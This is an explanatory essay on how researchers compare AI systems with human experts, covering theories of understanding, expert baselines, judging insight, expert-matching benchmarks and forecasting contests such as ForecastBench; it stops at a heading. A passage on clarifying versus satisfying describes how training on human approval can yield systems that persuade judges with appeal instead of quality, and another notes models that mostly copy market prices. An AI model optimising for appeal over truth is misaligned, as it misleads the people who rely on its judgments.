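# Measuring whether AI systems understand the world better than human experts

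## What it means to understand something better than an expert

Large language models are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and write text in reply to requests. People ask them for forecasts, diagnoses, scientific hypotheses and policy advice, work that societies otherwise leave to experts. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing use of such systems as tutors, peer reviewers and scientists. Whether such a system understands a subject better than specialists do is partly a question of measurement. Researchers enter AI systems in forecasting contests against people, test them on questions whose answers they have withheld, have specialists grade ideas without telling them who or what wrote them, and follow up on discoveries that laboratories announce.

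An exam with an answer key shows who gets more answers right, but many of the questions experts work on have no answer key, such as why a fishery collapsed, whether a sanctions policy will work, or what consciousness is. What these researchers hope to detect can be called an *epistemic advantage*, where "epistemic" means concerning knowledge and belief. An AI system has an epistemic advantage over a specified group of people on a specified subject if it reaches truer or deeper accounts than they do under specified conditions of time, information and tools.

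### Facts, predictions and explanations

A machine could outdo an oceanographer on the tides in four ways. It could recall more facts, such as the height of every recorded spring tide in every harbour. It could predict more accurately, for instance by giving the time of tomorrow's high water to the minute when her prediction is ten minutes off. It could explain better, for instance why most coasts have two high waters a day even though the moon passes overhead only once. Or it could find a new explanation, as Isaac Newton did in 1687 when he derived the tides from the gravitational pull of the moon and the sun.

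Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at the next. Sailors used tables to predict tides centuries before Newton explained them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) points out that a randomised trial can support the claim that a drug brings about recovery without showing how the drug works. Conversely, geologists can explain why a fault slips but cannot predict the day it will happen.

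An *explanation* is an account of why something is so, not just a correct statement or forecast that it is so. Being able to recite an explanation is not enough for understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) reports an argument by the philosopher Duncan Pritchard about someone who learns from a reliable source that the moon's pull causes the tides. She then knows why the tides occur, but Pritchard expects her to keep asking questions until she grasps how the moon's pull produces them. *Understanding* is this kind of grasp of how the parts of something depend on one another, and a person or system shows it by answering questions about what would happen if things were different. According to the philosopher Henk de Regt, the feeling of having understood is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. That feeling is one reason judges of insight make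 mistakes.

The idea of testing understanding with what-if questions comes from James Woodward, a philosopher of science. In his view, "seeing" how a system fits together basically means being able to say how changing one element will or won't change others. A good car mechanic can do this for an engine she has never worked on. Someone who understands the tides can say what would happen if the moon were twice as far away (its tide-raising force would fall to an eighth). You can't work this out from a tide table, because it doesn't let you change the moon's distance.

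Questions about what would happen if something changed are about imagined interventions. An intervention sets a single factor to a new value in such a way that any effect on the outcome comes through that factor alone. For example, a falling barometer predicts a storm well, but pushing the needle down by hand does not change the weather, because the storm does not depend on the needle. A forecaster who had only ever read barometers would make excellent predictions but would be wrong about what happens when someone moves the needle.

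AI researchers have begun to build tests on the idea. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) introduces WhatIfBench, which asks language models 220 open-ended what-if questions. Of these, 113 are scientific or technical, 79 are from the humanities and social sciences, and 28 are mixed. Each question has its own scoring guide, which does not prescribe a single correct conclusion. That is sensible, since nobody has observed most of these imagined worlds, but it means the score depends on a judgment about how well the answer is reasoned.

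### What a table of falling objects understands

Researchers have not agreed on what it takes for a machine to understand something. Keyon Vafa, who studies what AI models have learned, told the Harvard Gazette that there is "definitely no consensus" (*Does AI understand?*, 2025). *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026), written by researchers in philosophy, psychology and computer science, gives the most useful overview of the disagreement. It treats understanding as a relation between a system and a target, and argues that any claim about understanding should specify both. In the question "Do language models understand language?", for example, the system could be a whole class of programs or one trained model, with or without internet access, and the target could be English syntax or the meanings of words.

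They then divide proposals for the relation itself into two families. On a *model-based* account, understanding consists in what the system has inside, such as a representation that mirrors the target's structure, while on an *ability-based* account it consists in what the system can do. Either account can add one or both of two requirements. The first is historical, that the model or ability came about through the right causal contact with the target. The second is experiential, that the system has certain feelings or a subjective point of view.

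To show that the choice matters, Chen and colleagues ask which of two imagined programs has the deeper understanding of falling objects. Both predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP holds a finite table of observed distances and returns the matching entry. EQUATION computes *d* = ½*gt*², where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared, and *t* is the time, so it predicts a fall of 19.6 metres after two seconds. Real objects fall slightly less far because air slows them. The measured distances in the table include this effect but the formula leaves it out, so LOOK-UP is right on 83% of the inputs in a certain test and EQUATION on 76%.

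If understanding is just the score on that test, LOOK-UP understands better than EQUATION. On a model-based account, EQUATION understands better, because it explicitly represents how distance depends on time, while the table contains only pairs of numbers. On an ability-based account, the answer depends on the choice of test. For example, if both programs are asked for the distance at 2.5 seconds, a time not in the table, EQUATION returns 30.6 metres and LOOK-UP has no answer. Chen and colleagues note that, in practice, AI researchers already tend to look for success on cases unlike those in training and to treat failure on them as a failure of understanding.

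The requirement about history gives a less clear result. If LOOK-UP's entries are real measurements, they come directly from real objects falling through air, so the program might understand something narrow (these falls, under these conditions) without understanding gravity. The example doesn't specify EQUATION's history, though a correct law is itself a sign that measurements shaped it at some point. The requirement about experience doesn't readily give an answer for either program.

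Woodward's questions distinguish them more finely than any single score. Someone with the formula can put in the moon's gravity, about 1.6 m/s², and find that an object there falls 3.2 metres in two seconds. But the formula is no more help than the table in predicting a fall through air twice as dense, because it has no term for air. EQUATION captures how a fall depends on gravity but not on the medium, so understanding can vary with the factor being asked about as well as in degree.

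Both kinds of account have problems. Inner structure seems to count for little if it doesn't affect behaviour. We would hesitate to say that someone understood Newton's law if she kept misapplying it, even if a scan found the law encoded in her brain. Performance, on the other hand, is only ever measured on a finite sample of cases, and developers can train a system towards a test until the score means little. Chen and colleagues give the example of the bar examination. A high mark is good evidence that a law student understands the law, because in people it tends to go with other qualities, such as experience and the ability to handle new cases. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, scored in the top tenth, but nothing guarantees that it also has those other qualities. Comparisons with experts should therefore treat test results as evidence of understanding and use tests that a lookup table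 would fail. How a good predictor works inside is a separate question, to be answered by experiment.

The definition of epistemic advantage has an "or" in it because, as the falling objects also show, one model can be truer on the test (LOOK-UP) while another is deeper (EQUATION). Each account of understanding defines depth fairly precisely. On a model-based view rooted in the work of the philosopher Philip Kitcher, a model is deeper if it includes more basic principles. Newton's laws, for example, are deeper than Kepler's laws of planetary motion, which follow from them. On an ability-based view, depth means succeeding more broadly, including on what-if questions. Philosophers still dispute whether a false idealisation, such as a frictionless plane, can be part of understanding or only an aid to reaching it. Researchers can run a comparison without resolving that dispute, but anyone who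 claims that a machine has overtaken the experts should say whether it is right more often or understands something more basic.

### Better than whom

The other half of the comparison is the *expert baseline*, which covers how well the humans performed, who they were, how much time they had and what resources they could use. Small changes to this baseline can reverse the verdict. In an invented example, twenty fisheries have collapsed, later surveys have established the main cause of each collapse, and an AI system that has not seen the surveys correctly names the cause of 12. The human figures below are also invented.

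| Expert baseline | Causes named correctly, of 20 | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One biologist, one hour, from memory | 7 | The AI system |
| One biologist, one hour, with a search engine | 11 | The AI system, barely |
| One biologist, one month, with search and catch records | 14 | The biologist |
| A team of five, one month, with all of this and the AI system's answers | 17 | The team |

The system is the same in every row, but depending on the row, one could truthfully report that AI beats marine biologists or that marine biologists beat AI. Which row matters depends on the use. A fisheries minister who needs an answer by this evening should look at the first two, while anyone who claims that AI understands more than current science must show that it beats the team. In the bottom row, a team that has the system's answers should never do worse than the system. If it does, it is failing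 to recognize when the system is right. Reports should also state the conditions under which the system worked, since a model with an hour of computing, a database and fifty attempts can perform differently from the same model answering once.

People unintentionally choose baselines that flatter humans. Chen and colleagues take up a complaint by the philosopher Cameron Buckner, who coined the word "anthropofabulation" for the habit of holding machines to an idealised standard of human performance that actual people do not meet. They also observe that humans, like AI systems, can be assessed at different levels. Graduates of a particular institute, the same graduates with pencil and paper, and the scientific community as a whole are all valid comparison groups, and they understand different amounts.

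### Understanding the world and building technology

A system that writes working software or designs a better battery has plainly done something that experts value, but it is much less clear whether the system understands politics, history or philosophy better than they do. In *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (Forethought, 2024), Lukas Finnveden gives reasons to distinguish understanding and predicting the world from building new technologies. His central examples of the first are forecasting, policy development, geopolitical strategy and philosophy. The second includes coding, AI research, biological research and development, and building robots.

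Finnveden lists four differences between building and understanding. Building usually gets better empirical feedback, and it is easier to model precisely with mathematics. It is also more modular, whereas understanding relies on combining messy information from many disciplines. Finally, building is usually less political, so political bias does less damage and needs less correction. He concedes that all four differences have exceptions.

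Feedback matters most here, because it determines both how a system learns and how outsiders can check it. A programmer runs the code and sees within seconds whether it works. An adviser who says that a tariff will cause a recession waits years, sees one outcome, and never learns what would have happened without the tariff. Finnveden adds that developers find it hard to train a system towards a goal they cannot measure. It is easier to tell whether an AI has persuaded someone than whether it has persuaded them of something true, and easier to tell whether it has produced a powerful technology than whether it has correctly forecast if releasing that technology would be catastrophic. If he is right, we should expect AI systems to surpass people first where results are easy to check, and should be cautious about inferring from success there that they also understand strategy or ethics better.

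This line only roughly matches the one between understanding and building, though. Mathematics builds nothing, yet a proof can be checked step by step, and a forecast of next week's inflation figure can be checked next week. How difficult and slow it is to find out who was right seems to explain more than whether a subject is about understanding or building.

### The objection that language models know nothing

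Some critics reject the comparison. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) argue in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* that language models are not epistemic agents, because they form no beliefs and have no model of the world. A language model assigns probabilities to the possible next fragments of text, picks one, and repeats. The paper describes this as a walk on an enormous graph of linguistic transitions, with nothing in the procedure that distinguishes a true continuation from a false one.

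Quattrociocchi and colleagues compare seven stages of human judgment with seven stages of text generation and find a "fault line" at each. In their account, people start from perception and social life and interpret situations, while models start from text alone and split it into tokens. Human judgment draws on lived experience, motives and causal reasoning, where models have only statistical association. People can also notice that they don't know something and withhold judgment, and they have a stake in being right. Quattrociocchi and colleagues call the resulting condition "Epistemia", in which plausible language replaces evaluation and readers feel they know something without having judged it. They argue that better scores would not solve this, because the condition persists even when the outputs are accurate and well calibrated.

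Even if they are right about everything inside the machine, we can still give the twenty fisheries to the system and to the biologists and count how many causes each identifies correctly. Marchal and colleagues take roughly this view. They define an epistemic agent by what it does, whether or not it is capable of justified belief, and add that a system can produce justified outputs without any understanding of truth, so long as it reliably tracks it. *Beyond Epistemia* (Cabitza and Colombo, 2026), a direct reply to the fault lines, makes the point with the example of a telescope, which does not perceive as an observer does, although astronomy depends on it. Cabitza and Colombo also object that the seven-stage comparison considers the human together with institutions, instruments and colleagues who catch mistakes, but considers the model on its own.

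Cabitza and Colombo deny that a language model understands what it writes. They place understanding and responsibility in the wider practice of the people who prompt, check and use it. On their view, an epistemic advantage might belong to a laboratory that uses a model, but never to the model itself.

Part of the objection still holds. Quattrociocchi and colleagues call it a category error to evaluate only the product, because a right answer from a process without checks is weak evidence that the next answer will be right. LOOK-UP is the extreme case, since it scores 83% but gives no answer at 2.5 seconds. But the remedies they recommend are also tests of behaviour: whether the system declines to answer when it should, whether its conclusions follow interventions, and whether it still performs well when familiar correlations break. Their evidence for the causal fault line is behavioural too.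 It is a drop in performance on unfamiliar or hypothetical causal relationships, which a later model may not show. The objection is therefore a good reason to test outputs with harder questions, but it doesn't invalidate comparing them.

Someone must still decide which output is better, which takes a different skill from producing one. *Generation* is producing good reasoning, and *recognition* is telling good reasoning from bad. Chen and colleagues list both among the abilities that philosophers have proposed as marks of understanding, describing generation as constructing scientific models and recognition as evaluating competing explanations.

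## Why insight is hard to score

The people best able to recognize which of two accounts of a subject is better are usually the experts whom the AI system might surpass. They can mark the system's work if it knows less than they do, but if it knows more, its best answers may look to them like mistakes. The *judge*, meaning the person or AI system that decides how good an answer is, is then like a layperson listening to a specialist. Philosophers have long worried about this problem. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from a pretender.

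### The novice and the two experts

*Experts* (Goldman, 2001) gives the modern version of the problem. Two people who claim to be experts disagree, and a novice has to decide whom to believe without first becoming an expert himself. He can't test their answers against his own opinions, because he has none on the subject or doesn't trust the ones he has. Much of what they say is also *esoteric*, Goldman's word for statements the novice can't check, as opposed to *exoteric* statements, which he can. For example, a patient can tell whether her rash went away after she used a cream, but not whether the cream blocks a particular receptor.

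So the novice assesses the experts instead of their answers. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence he might use: how each expert argues against the other, how many other experts agree with each, what ratings and credentials third parties have given them, what interests might bias them, and how often they have been right before. Some of these are much more reliable than others when one of the experts is an AI system.

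Performance in argument is the sign of expertise that becomes least reliable when the expert is an AI system. Goldman thinks a listener who can't assess the content of a debate may still infer that one expert probably knows more if she rebuts every point and her opponent never manages to answer hers. He treats quick, smooth replies as a weaker sign, and warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them without the knowledge. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, expects well-prepared debaters to outshine experts every time, unless the experts are skilled debaters too. A language model can produce a fluent rebuttal of almost any claim within seconds, including true ones. Good rebuttals are evidence of knowledge only if knowledge is the best explanation for them, and the enormous amount of argument a language model has learned from is another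 good explanation.

Agreement between experts is trickier to interpret, because its weight can depend on whether they judged independently. Suppose a geologist calls a slope unsafe 80% of the time when it is unsafe and 20% of the time when it isn't. If the odds were even beforehand, her verdict of "unsafe" raises the probability that the slope is unsafe to 80%. A second, equally reliable geologist who surveys the slope independently and reaches the same verdict raises it to 94%. A follower who repeats whatever the first geologist says leaves it at 80%, although he is right as often as she is. Goldman generalises this, arguing that a second opinion adds nothing if its holder is just as likely to go along with the first expert when she is wrong as when she is right. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that going by the number of experts on each side is often a bad idea but denies that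 the principle behind Goldman's argument is true in general.

Agreement among fifty runs of one model is fairly close to agreement among fifty followers of the same person. It is some evidence that an answer is right if the model's answers vary more on questions it gets wrong, but an error learned in training will appear in all fifty runs. Agreement among models from different companies is better evidence, though they have learned from much of the same public text, and it's hard to say how much better. Levy points out that independence is difficult to assess even among scientists, who all rely on one another, because the right amount of deference varies by field and only insiders know what it is.

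Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, since the people who award a degree certify that the candidate has mastered what they consider fundamental. A credential can therefore show that a system matches its examiners, but not that it surpasses them. Goldman also considers evidence about experts' interests, and for an AI system the relevant financial interest is the developer's. He cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. This is a reason to give outside tests more weight than a developer's own.

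A track record is still the best way for a novice to judge an AI system's expertise. Goldman points out that novices may be unable to check a statement today but able to check it later. In 2001, hardly anyone could have said whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to tell. Someone who keeps getting such statements right must know something the novice doesn't, even if the novice never finds out what it is. Models are easier to test this way than people, because a researcher can put a thousand questions to a model in an afternoon. But the record covers only the version tested, and it is an average. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) notes that a source can be reliable on average and still fail to recognise the limits of its reliability in a specific case. Novices will also never be able to check some statements,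 such as claims about what consciousness is.

Levy doubts that such criteria can help someone who has no idea whom to trust, because using them well also takes expertise. He thinks they only extend trust from sources we already rely on to new ones, so they help people who already trust the right sources. This objection seems right about independence and debating skill, but weaker for a long public record of dated predictions, which anyone can compare with what happened.

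Philosophers also dispute whether an AI system can be an expert at all. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies that high predictive accuracy amounts to genuine expertise. In *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, DuVall (2026) finds Goldman's definition of an expert outdated for language models and concludes that they can be credible experts in limited circumstances. Majszak and Sartori (2026) argue in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority* that the analogy with experts was meant only to show that AI can be a source of authority and trust. Researchers can compare AI systems with human experts without resolving this dispute or the objection that language models know nothing.

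### Clarifying or merely satisfying

Even a judge who understands a claimed insight responds to more than whether it is true. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* asks what makes a conceptual clarification "actually clarifying, rather than just satisfying". In the eighteenth century, the chemist Joseph Black distinguished heat from temperature, which explained why melting ice takes in heat without getting warmer. People who understood the distinction could answer new questions, such as why a bucket of ice stays cold longer than a bucket of equally cold water on a warm day. If Black had instead announced that cold is the memory of fire, some of his listeners might have felt just as enlightened, but the claim would not have helped them answer new questions.

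*Ground truth* is an answer that doesn't depend on the judge's opinion. A thermometer provides it for the temperature of ice, programmers get it by running the code, and forecasters get it by waiting to see what happens. A *conceptual question* has no accessible ground truth and no agreed method for answering it, so people make progress by weighing arguments. One example is whether a digital mind could be conscious. A wrong answer might lead people to mistreat minds that matter or hand the future to minds that feel nothing.

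Forethought says that people are poor at judging, in real time, whether a conceptual clarification really clarifies anything. Training a system on whatever people find helpful could therefore produce one that is good at persuading them. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which also explains why a test score becomes less meaningful when a system is trained towards the test. Forethought expects most tools to become fairly useful before this matters, and expects problems to begin when developers try to make them excellent. Any claim that a system outdoes human experts would therefore be subject to this problem.

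An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. Suppose each essay has a quality *q* and an appeal *s*, which are independent and normally distributed, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The judge sees only the total *q* + *k*·*s*, where *k* is how strongly appeal sways him, and he picks the essay with the highest total out of 100.

The highest of 100 standard normal values averages about 2.51. The judge's totals have a standard deviation of √(1+*k*²), so the winning total averages about 2.51·√(1+*k*²). On average, quality contributes 1/(1+*k*²) of any total, so the winner's expected quality is about 2.51/√(1+*k*²), and its expected appeal is *k* times that.

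| How strongly appeal sways the judge (*k*) | Expected quality of the winner | Expected appeal of the winner | Essays an unswayed judge would need for about the same quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.51 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 16 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 2.38 | 3 |

A judge with *k* = 3 who chooses from 100 essays gets slightly less quality than an unswayed judge who chooses from three. Giving him 10,000 essays raises the expected quality of his choice to only 1.22, but raises its expected appeal to 3.65. If a human expert submits a single essay with a quality of 1 and average appeal, it is better than the typical winner from the pile of 100, but the judge gives it a total of 1 and the winner about 7.9. *Blind rating*, where judges don't know whether a person or an AI system produced the work, doesn't help, because the appeal is in the text.

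The result depends on quality and appeal being independent. In people's writing the two are probably correlated to some extent, since people tend to write more clearly about things they have thought through. With a correlation of 0.5 and *k* still at 3, the winner's expected quality recovers to 1.74. But appeal can also come at the expense of quality, for instance when a writer drops qualifications to sound bolder. With a correlation of −0.5, the winner's expected quality is −0.47, which is worse than picking an essay at random, and the more selective such a judge is, the worse his choice. A model that writes smoothly about everything weakens the link between clear prose and clear thought that readers have learned to rely on, though it would take experiments to find out how much.

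If an AI judge scores insight, the difficulty shifts to whoever has to evaluate that judge. Forethought calls this a regress and asks how anyone could ensure that subtle errors in the first AI systems shrink over successive rounds instead of compounding.

### Scoring by agreement with experts

One way to keep charm from affecting the score is to have experts decide in advance on the answers, or on what a good answer should include, and then measure how closely the system's answers match. This can show whether a system is as good as the experts, but not whether it is better. If an expert is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions, a perfect system will agree with her 90% of the time and score lower than a system that copies her mistakes too, which will agree with her 100% of the time.

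If an expert is right on 90% of the questions, a perfect system will agree with her on 90% of them. So will a system that repeats all of her mistakes and adds as many of its own, though it is right only 80% of the time. A low agreement score is more informative, because a system that agrees with this expert on just half the questions can't be right on more than 60% of them. To find out whether the system or the expert is right more often, someone has to find another way to settle the questions on which they disagree.

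*T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that scores explanations by how closely they match expert reasoning. It covers seven tasks in cosmology, psychology and medicine. One task is to predict from a patient's records whether they will develop sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. For each task, an AI research tool drafted a list of criteria from the literature, and specialists corrected it until they thought it captured their field's knowledge. One criterion for sepsis is that patients over 65 are at greater risk.

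A language model then splits each explanation into single claims, discards the unsupported and irrelevant ones, groups the rest by criterion and scores each group 1, ½ or 0. "The patient is at risk as they are 72 years old" earns 1, while the same claim about a patient of 64 may earn ½. The final score is the average over all the claims, with discarded claims and those that match no criterion counted as 0. If an explanation makes four claims, and three match criteria perfectly while the fourth describes a real warning sign that no clinician has noticed yet, it scores 0.75. It would score 1 without the fourth claim.

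Havaldar and colleagues ran six models on 100 examples per task. GPT-5.2-Pro, with a plain prompt, scored 0.91 on recognising emotions in online comments and 0.43 on sepsis. Most correlations between the models' scores and their accuracy were weak or statistically insignificant. The researchers infer that today's high-performing models do not appear to rely on expert reasoning. The scores could mean that the models use good evidence that the experts' lists leave out, or that the written explanations have little to do with how the models reach their answers.

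Havaldar and colleagues designed T-FIX for doctors and astronomers who have to work with a model's explanations, and it suits that purpose. They don't present it as a test of whether a model is superior to experts. A clinician wants to know that the model has considered the patient's age and blood pressure before she acts on its warning, and a low score can show her that a correct answer rests on reasons she can't use. Once the criteria exist, T-FIX can also score new explanations without more of the experts' time.

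*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) applies the same idea to AI judges. It turns experts' reasoning about AI news reporting into standards that AI judges apply, and validates those judges by how well they match the experts' consensus on the quality of cited sources and the neutrality of answers. Matching the consensus is a sensible test of whether a judge can catch a shoddy source. But when the consensus is wrong, a judge that matches it perfectly will mark down a system that is right.

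### Is checking easier than producing?

People can often recognise answers they couldn't have produced, so insight may be easier to score than these difficulties suggest. It takes a while to find the two factors of 8,051, but anyone can check them by multiplying 83 by 97. Goldman relies on the same asymmetry when he observes that people who can't repair an air conditioner can see that it is working again. Levy concedes in a footnote that judging between rival answers arguably takes less expertise than answering from scratch, since the judge can build on whatever the rivals agree about.

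The asymmetry is greatest where a machine can do the checking, as with formal proofs and code. Even then, the check covers only the properties and cases someone thought to specify. The Leiden Declaration on AI and Mathematics, quoted by the philosopher Patrick Lin in the discussion under Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy*, warns that AI tools produce plausible arguments that are hard to distinguish from correct proofs. It extends the warning to computer-checkable proofs, because the computer's version of a concept may not match the one mathematicians use.

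A correct proof may not be an insight, either. In the same discussion, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran says that someone working at OpenAI told him they had generated about 1,000 mathematical papers with AI in a few weeks. Several dozen appeared to contain correct proofs of unsolved problems that people cared about, and about ten were worth reading. The story is second-hand and the numbers are rough, but it illustrates the difference between correctness and insight. A proof checker could confirm the several dozen proofs, but someone would still have to read the papers to find the ten.

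Informal arguments quickly get harder to check as they get longer. A reader who goes through fifty steps and is rightly 99% sure of each should be only about 61% sure that all fifty hold, if the doubts are independent. She also has to notice omissions. An account of why a fishery collapsed can be true in every sentence and still leave out the change in water temperature that did most of the damage, and she needs to know roughly what a marine biologist knows to spot that. A bad choice of concepts is even harder to catch, because the choice comes before any of the steps. Nobody could have discovered that heat and temperature are different by checking a calculation that used one word for both.

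*Claude for Excel is Transformative for Basic Spreadsheet Modeling and Analysis* (2026) describes the same problem for a simpler task. Evaluating an AI-built spreadsheet model takes expertise, so a beginner may have to trust the results. People gain that expertise by working hard to build such models themselves. If AI systems take over that work, it isn't clear how the next generation will learn to evaluate the models.

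Commenters at Daily Nous disagree about whether philosophical work can be checked. Lin argues that, apart from logic, philosophical claims usually have no clear, verifiable answer, so nobody can check them the way a mathematician would. Matthew Braham replies that much of philosophy can be checked, for example whether two of Kant's principles are equivalent or whether a theory collapses into the one it was designed to avoid. I think both are partly right. Readers can often show that an argument fails, which rules out many bad ones. But an argument that passes their checks may still have a false conclusion, and judges have to choose among the remaining arguments by impression.

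### Authorship as evidence

Readers who can't check a text thoroughly may go by who wrote it. In July 2026 the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel defended this habit, arguing that philosophy journals should reject AI-written submissions. He agrees that an argument's soundness doesn't depend on who produced it, but readers have limited time and often can't follow the nuances outside their own specialty. They need evidence about the quality of the evidence, and knowing that an expert wrote the text gives them some. An expert's choice of words reflects sensitivities she may not be aware of. She can't add these by approving a model's draft, because agreeing with a text as she reads it is very different from writing one.

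Dale Miller gives the best reply in the discussion. He says authorship is useful evidence about a random unpublished paper, but publication in *Ethics*, a leading journal, is such strong evidence of a paper's worth that it hardly matters whether a human wrote it. A commenter called Grumpy Logician objects that published papers vary a lot, even in top journals, and that the author has usually thought about the topic far more than the referees have. Miller accepts this for philosophers whose work he knows, but he isn't sure he should be any keener to read a paper by an unknown human than one by an AI system.

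Eli Alshanetsky points out that journals cannot publicly verify who wrote a paper, so a rule about authorship would depend on pledges and editors' hunches. Daily Nous' *If You Think You’re Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026) reminds referees that their suspicions may be wrong and calls the accuracy of AI detectors questionable.

Schwitzgebel's argument is sensible advice for a busy reader, but a researcher comparing AI systems with experts can't use it. Its premise is that human experts think better than language models, which is what the researcher is trying to test.

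### Ways round the problem

Researchers have tried several ways of relying less on a judge's impression:

- They ask AI systems and experts for forecasts on the same questions and wait for the events.
- They take a system that predicts well and examine whether it contains an explanation or something more like a table.
- They ask questions whose answers they already hold, preferably answers that appeared after the model's *knowledge cutoff*, the date after which its training text includes nothing. The main danger is *leakage*, in which information about the answer reaches the system anyway.
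- They have specialists rate ideas blind, then carry out the ideas and compare the results with the ratings.
- They test human judges on reasoning whose flaws they know in advance.
- They test AI systems as judges, for instance on arguments that people have already rated with care. They can also run a *consistency check*, which asks whether a system's answers can all be true together and needs no ground truth.
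- They give experts an explanation and measure what the experts can do afterwards that they couldn't do before, which is a *transfer test*.
- They follow up the discoveries that laboratories announce and see which ones hold.

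## Prediction contests between AI systems and experts

Forecasting contests score answers against what happens, so nobody has to judge which contestant has more insight. For example, the organisers might ask whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel on 30 June. People and AI systems each give a probability, and on 1 July anyone can look up the price. Contestants can't have learned the answer beforehand, and they get no credit for arguing persuasively for the wrong one.

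### How to score a forecast

The usual measure is the *Brier score*, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A score of 0 is perfect, and 1 means complete confidence in the wrong answer. A forecaster who gives 90% to a ceasefire that happens and 70% to an election victory that doesn't scores 0.01 and 0.49. Her average is 0.25, the same as if she had said 50% both times.

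Forecasters get their best (lowest) expected Brier score by stating the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance of an event is *q* but states *p*, she should expect a score of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which simplifies to (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). Her stated forecast doesn't affect the second term, and the first is zero only when *p* = *q*.

*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. For example, when a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. A perfectly calibrated forecaster can still be nearly useless. In a town where it rains on 30 days out of 100, someone who says 30% every morning is calibrated and scores 0.21. Another forecaster says 90% on 20 of the days, and it rains on 18 of them. He says 15% on the other 80, and it rains on 12 of them. He is just as well calibrated but gets a better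 score, 0.12, because he can tell wet days from dry ones.

Contests need many questions to tell good forecasters apart. If each event in a contest has a 60% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 60% beats one who says 70% by an average of only 0.01 per question in Brier score. On a single question, luck typically shifts the difference by about ten times that. The better forecaster would need nearly 400 independent questions to expect a lead of two standard errors, the usual rough threshold for ruling out luck.

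### ForecastBench

The standard human benchmark in this field is the *superforecaster*, a person with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues, in which superforecasters distinguished events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters did 60 days ahead.

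The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Software generates half of its questions from data series such as share prices and conflict records, and the other half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. In October 2025 the superforecasters led with a Brier score of 0.081, where lower is better, against 0.101 for AI, according to Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026). Around then, Nate Silver predicted that AI would take 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while Tyler Cowen expected it in one or two, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*.

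Cowen's guess looks better so far. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best came from Cassi AI, a British startup whose software breaks a question into parts, searches for recent information and combines several models' forecasts. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. On questions built from data series, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard.

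"Indistinguishable" here means that the test did not detect a difference, which doesn't prove that there is none. For Cassi the p-value was 0.41, so equally accurate forecasters would show a gap at least as large as the one observed about 41% of the time. For the submissions from xAI and Google DeepMind it was about 0.15, which is closer to evidence that the superforecasters are still ahead. The institute says that the results fit parity better than AI superiority.

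The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to extrapolate statistically to compare them with the AI systems of 2026. It warns that this extrapolation gets less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticises this baseline because the superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone and updated little. Superforecasters normally argue in teams and keep revising their forecasts, and Good Judgment cites randomised trials in which teams beat individuals. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions to clients, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but its complaint is fair. A reader of the institute's October 2025 update had complained of the opposite bias, because the institute compared one model's forecast with the median of a crowd of superforecasters, which is usually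 better than most of the crowd's members. Both objections can be right, since the baseline is stronger than one superforecaster and probably weaker than a team working together.

It is harder to tell whether the AI systems forecast at all on market questions or mostly copy the price. Good Judgment points out that an earlier model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) reanalysed the leaderboard as of 11 August, when it covered 527 forecasters. Among those with enough resolved market questions to test, 442 did worse than the price they had been given, and none reliably beat it once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. Without that allowance, 527 tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce about 26 spurious winners. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest to beating the price. Parity between them on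 these questions could therefore mean that both have roughly matched a crowd of bettors.

Good Judgment also describes a Financial Times test on the US central bank's interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system matched the market but relied heavily on market-based trackers. Before the September 2025 decision, the superforecasters held their forecast of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s. The bank did cut rates, but on a single question that difference in forecasts changes the Brier score by less than 0.01.

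### The Metaculus tournaments

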